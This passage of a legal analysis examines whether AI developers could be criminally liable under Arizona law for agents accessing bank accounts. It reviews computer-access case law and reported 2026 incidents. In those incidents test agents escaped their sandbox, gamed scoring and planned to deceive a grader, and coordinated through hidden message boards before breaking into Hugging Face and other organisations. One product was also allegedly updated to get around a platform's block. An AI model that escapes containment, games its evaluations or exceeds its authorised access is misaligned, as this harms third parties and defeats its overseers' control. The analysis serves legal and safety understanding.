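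*Facebook v. Power Ventures* (Ninth Circuit, 2016) is closer to the dispute over bank agents. Power Ventures ran a website that showed a person's contacts from different social networks on one page. Users gave it access to their Facebook accounts, which it used to send their friends an advertisement for itself. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter and blocked Power's IP address, but Power switched addresses and continued.

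The court accepted that Power could reasonably have thought at first that the users' consent was enough. After the letter, Power also needed Facebook's permission. The judges compared this to a woman lending a friend the key to her safe deposit box. If he turns up at the bank with a shotgun and the bank bans him, he can't go back in just because he still has her key. He needs her permission to open the box and the bank's permission to enter the building.

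That was a civil case, but the Ninth Circuit had upheld a criminal conviction on similar reasoning a few days earlier. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), a recruiter had left his firm, which cancelled his login. People working with him then got into the firm's database with the password of his former assistant, who still worked there and had agreed to share it. The court held that she could not restore a permission that the firm had withdrawn. Judge Stephen Reinhardt dissented, warning that the majority had no workable way to separate this from ordinary password sharing, such as logging in to a bank's website to pay a spouse's bill when the bank forbids it.

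The Ninth Circuit reached the opposite result in *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022). hiQ collected information from public LinkedIn profiles to tell employers which of their staff might leave, and continued after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. The court found that hiQ probably had not acted without authorisation, because anyone could read the profiles without logging in. It distinguished *Power Ventures*, where the data was behind a login. The ruling therefore helps an agent that reads a bank's published interest rates, but is little help to one that logs in to an account.

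### Why a letter matters more than the small print

*Power Ventures* also holds that breaking a website's terms of use does not by itself violate the federal law. Few people read these terms, and companies can change them at any time. If a breach were a crime, each bank could decide what counts as a crime on its website. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has had a similar policy of not charging people under the federal computer-crime law merely for breaking a website's terms, but that policy does not bind Mayes.

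A cease-and-desist letter is different because it tells a particular company to stop particular conduct. Arizona's criminal code generally applies a crime's stated mental state to every part of the crime. Prosecutors may therefore have to show that a developer knew both that its agent was logging in and that it had no authority to do so. A developer that relied on its customers' consent could honestly say it did not know it lacked authority, but that would be much harder to say after a letter from the bank.

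A technical block falls somewhere in between. The judges in *Power Ventures* noted that getting round a blocked internet address does not by itself make access unauthorised, since the user may not realise he has been blocked, or why. Banks' fraud filters also block genuine customers by mistake. But a developer that rewrites its software to get past a block clearly knows the block is there.

On this reasoning, the banks' October 2026 restrictions would support a criminal charge better than their long-standing rules against sharing passwords, which would help little. But JPMorgan and Citi were referring to outside agents in general, and a letter addressed to OpenAI would be much more useful to a prosecutor. No bank is publicly known to have sent one.

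### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important recent case involves Comet, a web browser that the AI startup Perplexity released in 2025. Comet runs on the user's own computer and has an optional assistant that can buy things for her. When she asks the assistant to find a kettle on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. If she has signed in to Amazon, the assistant works inside her account.

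Amazon objected before the launch and again afterwards. One of its main complaints was that Comet did not identify the assistant as an AI agent, which made it hard for Amazon to block. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleged that it put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025 and that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get round it. In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) wrote that Perplexity had agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies reached terms, and had then "changed course".

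Amazon sued Perplexity in November under the federal law and California's equivalent. It called Comet's conduct a trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick", as quoted in Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025). Perplexity called Amazon's legal threats bullying and an attempt to limit users' choice.

Amazon won at first. On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal trial court in San Francisco barred Perplexity from sending agents into Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had obtained. She relied on *Power Ventures*, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). In her view, Comet had the user's permission but also needed Amazon's, which it lacked. The order never took effect because the courts suspended it while Perplexity appealed (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, *Who's Really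 at the Keyboard?*, 2026). Civil-liberties and internet groups supported the appeal, including the ACLU (*Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026) and the EFF (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026).

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the order. It was the first federal appeals court to rule on AI agents under this law, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, wrote for three judges that Perplexity had probably not accessed Amazon's computers at all. The federal law punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person or a company, and the assistant is only a tool. Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, so it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the assistant's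 help.

Two points about criminal law supported that conclusion. First, American courts resolve real doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour, and they read this law the same way in civil cases. Second, if Perplexity's access was illegal, its users might be guilty of helping, and the judges thought it unlikely that Congress wanted to make criminals of people who shop with an AI browser.

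The ruling helps developers, but it is narrower than it looks. The court did not reach the issue of permission, so *Power Ventures* is still the Ninth Circuit's law on whose permission counts. Smith added that a developer might control an agent enough to be the one gaining entry, that Perplexity might still be liable under other kinds of law, and that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service.

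Under this reasoning, if the customer is the one who accesses the computer, she may also be the one who lacks authority when the company has forbidden agents. The court plainly did not want to make her a criminal, and that concern was one reason for its reading of "access", but it did not rule that she is safe from criminal liability.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, leaving the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case returned to the trial court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. It now accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted, according to Constantin (2026),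 in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The judges limited the August ruling to the record in front of them, so it may not protect Perplexity if Amazon can prove that accusation about a fact they relied on. The amended complaint was the latest reported step by late 2026, and no court has given a final judgment.

Constantin thinks Amazon is moving from hacking law to contract law. Amazon began blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, that same weekend, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. Muse's users saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke the conditions they had accepted. Banks could do the same. Such a notice would help a bank sue for breach of contract, but it would do less to prove that the developer committed a crime, because the customer, not the developer, sees it.

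### Where Arizona's law may differ

An Arizona judge could accept everything in the Perplexity ruling and still decide a bank case differently, for several reasons.

The Ninth Circuit used the Supreme Court's definition of "access" from *Van Buren*, which is entering a computer system or a part of it. Arizona's definition includes instructing a computer. Perplexity's servers produced instructions that became clicks on Amazon's website, and a prosecutor could argue that this counts as access. But the Ninth Circuit found for Perplexity under California's law, even though that law also defines access broadly and covers a person who *causes* access as well as one who gains it. Arizona's ban on simply accessing a computer does not mention causing access, so the prosecutor's argument is possible but not especially strong.

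Where the agent runs could matter more. Comet works in a browser on the customer's computer. At its launch, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent used a browser on OpenAI's own servers, so those servers communicated with the websites it visited. That is much closer to what Power Ventures did. A developer could reply that it was only lending the customer a computer and that the customer decided which websites to visit. That reply is reasonable for a simple errand, but less so when the software chooses most of the steps itself.

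Arizona's phrase "exceeds authorization of use" also differs from the federal "exceeds authorized access". Van Buren was allowed to access the database records he looked up, but he misused that access. Under Arizona's wording, a prosecutor could argue that he went beyond the use his department had authorised.

Arizona's criminal code requires courts to give its words their fair meaning instead of reading them as narrowly as possible. Arizona courts have still favoured the defendant when a criminal law remains ambiguous, so this rule gives Mayes only a slight advantage over a federal prosecutor.

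### The four agents in Phoenix

The agent that pays the $120 electricity bill has the customer's permission and does what she asked. The argument that its access is unauthorised is weak, and weakest if the agent runs in her own browser, because on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning she is the one who logged in. The argument becomes serious if the agent runs on the developer's servers, the bank has told the developer in writing to stop, and the developer has changed its software to get past the bank's block. Those are roughly the facts of *Power Ventures*. If Mayes is mostly looking at customers who shared their passwords, she will probably need evidence of similar facts.

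If the customer asks only for her balance and the agent moves $5,000, her permission does not cover the transfer. *Van Buren* would help the defence, since her password opens the transfer page as well as the balance page and the agent did not get past any barrier. But Arizona's wording on exceeding authorised *use* fits this case well, and a transfer alters the bank's data, which could make it a class 2 felony. The case for a lack of authority is therefore fairly strong, but it is harder to say who acted without it. The Ninth Circuit treated the assistant as the user's tool because it was carrying out her wishes, and this agent was not carrying out the customer's. That makes the developer a more natural suspect, but a prosecutor would still have to show that someone at the company *knowingly* altered the data.

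The escaped agent that logs in with a bank employee's password has no permission from anybody. An employee who carelessly leaves a password in public code has not invited strangers to use it. The developer cannot rely on *hiQ* either, because the records are behind a login. It also has no customer to name as the real user, and it was running the agent in its own test. This is probably the strongest case for unauthorised access against a developer, although the developer can still argue that it did not know its agent was in the bank.

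The likely charge would be light if the agent only copied customer records, since reading data is a class 6 felony. It would rise to class 2 if the agent also deleted a log to hide what it had done, or if it knocked out online banking. For the outage, a prosecutor would have to prove only recklessness, meaning that the defendant was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregarded it.

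The easiest case is a thief who tells an agent to use stolen passwords. He has no authority from the customers or the bank, he intends to take the money, and his use of their passwords is a false pretence under Arizona's definition. Having software enter the passwords would not be a defence. The reasoning that makes him guilty also protects the agent's developer, because if the person directing the agent is the one who accesses the bank, the developer is not.

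## What AI developers knew about the risk

By 5 July 2026, OpenAI's staff knew that agents in a hacking test had taken over one of the company's internal systems. OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, and within a week its agents had broken into another company. These events are the best public evidence that a developer saw a danger and continued testing, but none of them involved a bank.

To prove recklessness, a prosecutor has to show that somebody was aware of the risk, so it matters more here when people at OpenAI learned of it than how much damage the agents did.

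### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and use security weaknesses in software. Each task requires an agent to break into a target program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without some of the safeguards in its products. The two models involved in the break-in were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and never meant to release. The research model did most of the damage.

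The agents left their isolated environment on 8 July and reached the internet. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for several of its internal services. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the attacker between 9 and 13 July, and estimated that the attacker spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems. Fortune (2026) reported that most of the actions failed.

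Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company had found no tampering with its public models and datasets, and had told law enforcement agencies.

OpenAI did not recognise its own agents at first. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged odd activity inside OpenAI's network, and the next day investigators connected it to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and the public on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

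In that first public account, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That is true of the alert on 19 July, which came three days after Hugging Face's announcement. In August, Michael Dalton, a security engineer at OpenAI, told the Black Hat security conference that staff had not realised the models had broken out "for a second time", in The Philadelphia Inquirer's words, until Hugging Face disclosed the hack. The word "second" is important to a prosecutor because it implies that the models had broken out before and that OpenAI knew about it.

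Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. No attorney general has seriously suggested otherwise. His remark would help OpenAI against a charge that requires intent, but a company can be reckless without intending harm.

### What OpenAI saw before the attack

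OpenAI has published a fairly detailed chronology of the two months before the break-in. The company reconstructed much of it afterwards, so the table separates what the agents did from what people at the company are known to have noticed at the time.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed then |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent with a spreadsheet task tried to get past its internet block and failed | Nothing, as far as is known |
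| 12–13 May | Agents in training began leaving notes for one another | Nothing, as far as is known |
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet and used Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed by mistake | At about this time, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a hacking test gained administrator control of an internal service | An alert led staff to the test, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it |
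| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy use of that service knocked it out | Staff found the takeover and shut the service down |

The decision on 27 June to let a test continue looks worst for OpenAI. Staff had traced suspicious activity to the test and seen that the agents were using an internal service to exchange messages and move around the network. The agents kept control of the service for another week. Under rules OpenAI adopted after the break-in, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

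On 5 July, OpenAI removed the agents' access, blocked the weaknesses it had found and reported the flaw to the company that makes the software. A defence lawyer could argue that OpenAI had repaired the fault and reasonably thought the tests were safe to restart, and that the agents then found a different way out. This argument has merit, but its weakness is that OpenAI repaired the software and then resumed testing with the same kind of agent, which had the same tendencies.

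According to the technical report, the leaders who handled the July incident did not understand the significance of the agents' messages. The team that saw the messages in May may never have told them. No public document identifies one person who knew about the internet access in May, the alert in June and the takeover in July. That helps OpenAI if a prosecutor has to find an individual who understood the risk.

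OpenAI accepts some of the blame. In its technical report, it concedes that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, uses the stronger "should have". The company also admits that monitoring the agents' written reasoning would probably have prevented the break-in. It was already doing this for most of the coding agents it used internally, but not during the hacking tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

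A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI must have known agents misbehave because it built such monitors. OpenAI could reply that it used them where it thought the risk was greatest and relied on the isolated environment to contain the remaining risk. Internal emails about why the tests had no monitoring would be better evidence than either argument.

### METR's investigation

OpenAI also let outside researchers examine what the agents had done. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI-safety organisation, to work at OpenAI for six days. They read or sampled about 1,300 records of individual agents' work and more than 70,000 messages and files.

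METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents had been in contact with one another, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. The agents were separate copies of the models, each working on its own task. About 700 of them went on to join the attack.

The agents' main motive seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Within hours, the group had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. The agents then worried that the scoring software would also check how they had obtained the flags and mark them down for cheating, so they looked for ways to deceive it, and many came to believe that Hugging Face's systems held clues. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the break-in could not have improved any agent's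 score.

According to OpenAI, one agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". Others called it unethical and refused to take part. This is poor evidence of what the company knew, because a model wrote it and OpenAI's monitors were not reading it. An employee's email saying the same thing would be very damaging.

The motive had nothing to do with money. This matters for banks because an agent could break into one without seeking customers' savings, if it concluded that the bank's computers held something useful for its task. However, an agent paying somebody's electricity bill is not being scored on a test, so it would not have the same motive.

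METR's report is good evidence about the agents' behaviour, with some limits. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential material, although METR says any removals important to the conclusions are noted. The researchers had so much to read that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

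*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) provides little information about what OpenAI knew. Greenblatt explains that the agreed scope excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and of its own investigation, as well as the message boards that agents had used in training since May. The attorneys general seem to have combined that earlier activity with METR's count for July in their September letter, which dates the collaboration of more than 1,200 agents to May.

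In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators admits to having thought that news reports of agents leaving notes for each other might be garbled. If a specialist who already knew about the break-in did not expect hundreds of agents to have organised it, OpenAI can fairly say that the scale was hard to foresee. OpenAI would find it much harder to say that about an escape, because its staff had seen one in May.

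### Which alleged warnings are documented

The fifteen Republican attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI in August said the company had been "on notice" of the danger. They relied on Reuters' unnamed sources for three warnings, which can be partly checked against OpenAI's later publications.

The attorneys general's claim that an agent had left notes for "future versions of itself" on how to escape is now mostly documented. OpenAI has confirmed that agents exchanged messages from May onwards and used them to share ways of reaching the internet. These notes were for other agents, but the danger is much the same. OpenAI has not said when its staff first read such instructions.

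The claim that monitoring systems were disconnected in earlier tests is still an allegation. OpenAI has admitted that it did not run its reasoning monitors on the July tests, but that is different from discovering that someone had disconnected them. The third claim, that employees struggled to keep up with the data from simultaneous tests, comes from four people whom Reuters did not name. It is plausible, given how long OpenAI took to find other incidents.

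In September, the coalition that included Mayes alleged more broadly that the industry had known about this behaviour "for years". It is well documented that developers have long known models can cheat. OpenAI itself cites a decade-old example in which an agent exploited a badly designed boat-racing game by circling to collect points and never finishing the race. But such examples do not show that developers knew a model would attack a company.

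Good evidence supports California's allegation that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack. The published record suggests that OpenAI missed most of the signs rather than ignored them. It is fair to say that the company ignored the signs on 27 June, although the staff on duty may have thought they were looking at a contained test.

Researchers found OpenAI's agents exchanging messages on a German wiki. The agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site, according to Fortune (2026), and the researchers inferred that employees had found out and shut the agents down. If that happened before July, some staff already knew by then that agents were causing trouble on other people's websites. The inference is reasonable but unconfirmed, and OpenAI's internal messages would show whether it is correct.

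### Other victims

The agents also affected organisations other than Hugging Face in July. A week after its first disclosure, OpenAI acknowledged that they had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read what was in the other two. Agents also took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud-computing company. Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

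Other cases emerged as OpenAI reviewed older records. An agent got into four Australian government systems on 18 June, including one for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI says it found this in mid-August, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). The company told the government on 10 September, in a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a list of such incidents, also records an attack in May on RubyGems, a library of shared code, and unauthorised activity on sites run by the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia.

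The Australian case could help either side in a criminal trial. OpenAI did not find the break-in for two months, which is a partial defence to a charge about 18 June because nobody can consciously disregard a break-in they have not noticed. But if a company repeatedly learns of its agents' intrusions months late, it knows that it cannot see what they are doing, and running more of them without better monitoring becomes harder to defend.

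### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's July disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. After reviewing 141,006 test sessions, it announced on 30 July that Claude had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, CTV News reported. The earliest case dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. By September its count had risen to four.

These cases began with a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, which left an environment connected to the internet when it should have been cut off. Anthropic had told Claude that everything it could reach was part of a simulation. In one case, a real company had the same name as the fictional target. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) adds that Anthropic saw no indication that its models were trying to cheat. "Rogue" hardly describes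 an agent that attacks a real company because its developer told it the company was imaginary, though the company suffers the same intrusion.

Meta acknowledged on 5 August that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. It blamed an error by Irregular, a firm that runs security tests for several developers, CTV News reported. Irregular's tests were also involved in the Anthropic cases and in a further OpenAI incident. Meta had an earlier warning in March, when an agent it used internally took an action nobody had requested and exposed company and user data to unauthorised engineers, according to *Meta's AI agent went rogue, exposing internal data to unauthorised engineers* (2026). Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. The incident involved no outsider's computer, but it is more relevant to customers' agents than a hacking test because the agent was doing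 ordinary work.

Google's Gemini model got into three companies' systems in May, during another test run by Irregular. According to Willison, Google knew by July but confirmed the incidents only in September, after The Wall Street Journal asked. Google said disclosure was unnecessary because the model had done no harm and had stopped each time it identified the company as real.

After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote that two disclosures in nine days "do not establish an industry pattern" but did show that the risk was real. With Meta's and Google's cases added, it seems fair to call this a pattern, at least for hacking tests, and to conclude that all four developers knew about the risk by early August at the latest.

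Even people whose job is to study AI risks did not immediately grasp this one. From 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI's disclosure, the UK government's AI Security Institute tested agents with developers' safeguards turned off and deliberately gave them internet access. It found 19 instances of unsanctioned actions by agents on the live internet, some aimed at real people and organisations. None of the attempts succeeded. A developer accused of gross carelessness that summer could point out that a government safety institute had made a similar misjudgment.

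### Cheating and breaking in

AI developers already knew before July that agents could cheat on tasks. OpenAI describes most cases as simple shortcuts, such as finding the answers on a public website. After the break-in, OpenAI reviewed its records and found that more complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the research model. Agents had mainly searched for hidden files or the code that scored them, inspected network or system settings, and tested the limits of their tools. The training reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques in the hacking test. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

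Cheating means finishing a task in a way the person who set it would not accept. A programming agent told to make software pass its tests might, for example, rewrite the tests. That is dishonest, but the agent is using files it is allowed to change, and nobody else's computer is involved. To break into a company, an agent also has to reach a system it has no permission to use, get past its security and continue despite any training against such behaviour, and most agents that cheat never do any of these things.

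Cheating can still lead to an attack, as it did in July, so frequent cheating is a reason to watch an agent closely. A developer that saw cheating increase and gave the agent access to bank accounts without extra checks would have to justify that decision. But OpenAI found the increase by looking back after the break-in, so it does not show what staff knew beforehand.

### From a test to a bank account

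Since 21 July, no large developer has been able to claim it did not know that test agents could break into other organisations. If an agent escaped from a test in September and entered a Phoenix bank, its developer could not call the general danger unforeseeable and would have to defend the precautions it took. It would hardly matter that earlier victims were not banks, because an escaped agent might obviously find a bank's computers.

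The inference is much weaker for a product that a customer uses at home. Agents in ExploitGym are instructed to hack, and OpenAI had removed protections that its products keep. According to Greenblatt, GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can also use, accounted for only about 5% of the activity. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI made that measurement itself, and even a low rate can produce incidents in a product with a huge number of users. But the result is a good reason not to assume that an agent paying bills will behave like one in a hacking test.

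The spreadsheet agent of 8 May complicates this defence. Nobody had asked it to hack anything, but when it could not open some files it needed, it tried to get round the block. The attempt failed and the model was still in training, so this one case is only modest evidence, but it resembles the financial-research case that OpenAI disclosed in September. A customer's agent that reaches a bank's login page is quite likely to get stuck too.

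Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, *OpenAI models' Hugging Face breach is a red flag for bankers* (Crosman, 2026) reported that the intrusion had not directly affected the financial industry, but treated it as a warning to banks using their own agents. The first public warning about agents in customers' accounts was probably the Axios report of 22 October. From then on, developers knew that banks suspected some agents of acting without instructions, even if many banks could not be sure. A developer that received a specific complaint from a bank, with a date and an account, would know much more, but no such complaint is public.

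## Can a company be guilty of what its agent did?

An Arizona court can convict a company of a felony, but only for something that people did or failed to do. An AI agent cannot commit a crime itself. Prosecutors would have to trace a bank intrusion to somebody at the company, usually somebody senior, and show that this person had the state of mind the crime requires. Most forms of computer tampering require knowledge or intent, which prosecutors probably couldn't prove if the agent had escaped or overstepped its limits.

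### What a crime requires

The Arizona Legislature's *13-201. Requirements for criminal liability* requires at least a voluntary act by a person, or a failure to perform a legal duty that the person was physically able to perform. *13-105. Definitions* defines an act as "a bodily movement" and a voluntary act as one performed consciously and with effort. The legislature plainly had human beings in mind, since software has no body to move. But a person who types an instruction or approves a test does move, so there is almost always a human act behind what an agent does. It is much harder to prove that the person had a culpable mental state.

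Arizona recognises four of these, and a manager at an AI developer could have any of them:

| Mental state | Arizona's definition, in short | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Her objective is to cause the result or do the act | She wants the agent to get into the bank |
| Knowledge | She is aware, or believes, that she is doing the act or that the circumstance exists | She learns that the agent is in the bank and keeps it running |
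| Recklessness | She is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and consciously disregards it | She knows agents have escaped from similar tests and approves another without fixing the cause |
| Criminal negligence | She fails to perceive such a risk | It never occurs to her that an agent could escape, though it would to almost any competent manager |

Recklessness and criminal negligence also require a "gross deviation" from what a reasonable person would do, which is much worse than ordinary carelessness. A person can act knowingly without knowing that she is breaking the law.

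No form of computer tampering requires only criminal negligence. Of the forms likely to matter in a bank, only disrupting a service can be committed recklessly, and the rest require knowledge or intent. The Arizona Legislature's *13-202. Construction of statutes with respect to culpability* allows strict liability, with no mental state to prove, for some crimes whose statutes don't specify one. But the only part of the tampering law that doesn't specify a mental state is about trapping a user on a website.

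Suppose the manager knew that test agents sometimes escaped, but not that one was copying a Phoenix bank's records. She did not knowingly access the bank, even if she was reckless. If the agent had crashed the bank's website instead, her recklessness might be enough.

Arizona has other crimes of recklessness, but they are hard to apply to AI agents in banks. Endangerment requires a risk of imminent death or physical injury. Criminal damage covers recklessly damaging another person's property. Arizona's general definition of property includes intangible things, so a prosecutor might bring this charge over ruined data, but it would not cover data that an agent only read.

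### How a company commits a crime

The Arizona Legislature's *13-305. Criminal liability of enterprises; definitions* gives three ways for an enterprise, which includes any corporation, to commit an offence:

1. It fails to perform a specific duty that the law imposes.
2. Its directors, or a "high managerial agent" acting within the scope of employment, engage in, authorise, solicit, command or recklessly tolerate the criminal conduct on its behalf.
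3. An ordinary agent of the company commits the offence on its behalf and within the scope of employment. This applies only to misdemeanours, petty offences and crimes whose own statute imposes liability on enterprises.

A high managerial agent is an officer or someone with comparable authority over company policy, so a junior engineer's felony would usually not be enough to convict the company in Arizona. Federal courts are harsher on companies. They generally hold a company responsible for a crime by any employee who was doing their job and meant to benefit the company.

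The forms of computer tampering likely to matter in a bank are all felonies. A prosecutor could argue that the tampering statute imposes liability on enterprises because it applies to a "person", which can include a corporation. But a great many Arizona crimes use that word, so if it were enough to impose liability on enterprises, the limit on the third route would have almost no effect.

The attorney general's office has used this law before. In October 2001, a worker at Far West Water & Sewer climbed into an underground sewage tank in Yuma, passed out from the gas and died. A subcontractor's employee died trying to rescue him. *State v. Far West Water & Sewer Inc* (Weisberg, 2010) recounts that the company had no permit system for entering tanks, no proper training and no rescue equipment. Its president and the head of its sewage division knew about the gas and the federal safety rules.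 About six months earlier, a consultant had told them what the company had to do, but the company hadn't done it.

The jury acquitted Far West of manslaughter but convicted it of negligent homicide, aggravated assault, endangerment and a workplace-safety crime. The trial court put the company on probation and imposed $1.77 million in fines and penalties. On appeal, Far West argued that only human beings could commit negligent homicide, assault or endangerment. The appeals court disagreed, noting that Arizona's definition of a person includes corporations. It also approved jury instructions under which the company's guilt depended on its senior managers. The foreperson who turned on the pumps while the worker was going in did not count as a senior manager.

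Prosecutors reached a different result after a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A year later, the county attorney reviewing the case found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, whose phone had been streaming a television show, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. An agent inside a bank has no safety driver, so prosecutors would often have no individual operator to charge instead of the company.

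### Is software an "agent" of the company?

A prosecutor would probably struggle to call an AI agent the company's agent in the legal sense, even though it acts for somebody in the everyday sense. The statute's definition covers officers, directors, employees and "any other person who is authorized to act" for the enterprise, which implies that every agent is a person. Arizona's definition of a person includhuman beings, companies, governments and other entities that can hold an interest in property, and a language model cannot own anything.

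The best argument on the other side is that the legislature wrote the law in 1977, when only people could act for a company, and meant it to cover whoever did the company's work. That is a sensible reading of the law's purpose, but a court would have to ignore the word "person" to accept it. Even if a court did, it would not help prosecutors much, because the AI would still be an ordinary agent, for whose felonies the company is not usually liable, and would still lack a mental state that Arizona law recognises.

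The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued that American statutes allow a limited liability company to have no human members and take its directions from software. Such a company would be a legal person and could own property, but nobody has suggested that the agents in Arizona's banks belong to one.

### The agent as an instrument

If an AI agent is not a person, prosecutors can treat it as a tool. A burglar who sends a drone through a window to fetch jewellery is guilty of stealing it, although he never touched it. In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), the legal scholar Gabriel Hallevy called this the "perpetration-via-another" model, the first of his three models for crimes involving AI. He compared the AI to an innocent person used to commit a crime, such as a small child whom an adult sends to steal.

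The Arizona Legislature's *13-303. Criminal liability based upon conduct of another* makes an adult with the required mental state guilty if he "causes another person" to do the criminal act, even if that person, such as a child, cannot form a culpable mental state. The words "another person" exclude software, but prosecutors do not really need this provision, because if the agent is a tool, its entry into the bank is the defendant's own act.

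American courts have already convicted someone who lost control of his program. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer. He meant it to spread unnoticed, but it multiplied much faster than he expected and crashed machines around the country. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, holding that prosecutors had to prove he intended to enter computers without authorisation, but not that he intended the damage.

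Morris wanted his program to enter other people's computers, so his case would help prosecutors against a developer that sent an agent into a bank on purpose and then lost control of it. It would help much less if the developer lost control before the agent entered a bank. No public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted its agents in a bank.

Knowledge is a more realistic possibility, since somebody can learn what the agent is doing while it is still running. If a bank told a manager at the developer on Monday that the company's agent was inside a payment system, and she let it run until Friday, she knew about the access from Monday. American courts also often treat a person as knowing a fact if she strongly suspected it and deliberately avoided finding out. An email proposing to leave monitoring off so that nobody would have to report what it found would be powerful evidence of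 that, but a decision to leave it off to save money would not.

The argument that an AI agent is a tool can help the developer when customers use the agent. In the Perplexity case in August 2026, the Ninth Circuit regarded the assistant as the user's tool.

### Managers who tolerated the risk

The phrase "recklessly tolerated" may help prosecutors less than it seems to against a company that keeps running agents it cannot control, because Arizona defines criminal conduct as an act or omission together with its mental state.

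If a human engineer knowingly hacks a bank for her employer and a vice-president suspects it but does nothing, the company can be guilty of knowing access. The engineer has committed every element of the crime, and the vice-president has recklessly tolerated it. If an AI agent carries out the same intrusion instead, nobody has *knowingly* accessed the bank, so there is no complete crime for the vice-president to tolerate.

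A prosecutor could answer that this rewards a company for replacing staff with software, which the legislature can't have wanted. The attorneys general made a similar argument when they said the July break-in would have been a crime if a person had done it. This argument is a good reason to change the law, but it is weaker as an interpretation of current law. In the Far West trial, the state itself told the jury that it had to prove the senior managers' culpable mental state.

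The route works better for a charge of disrupting a service, because the managers' own recklessness is a sufficient mental state for that crime. Prosecutors would need to prove that someone senior knew of a substantial risk that an agent would escape and take down somebody's service but ran it anyway without justification, and that this decision caused the outage.

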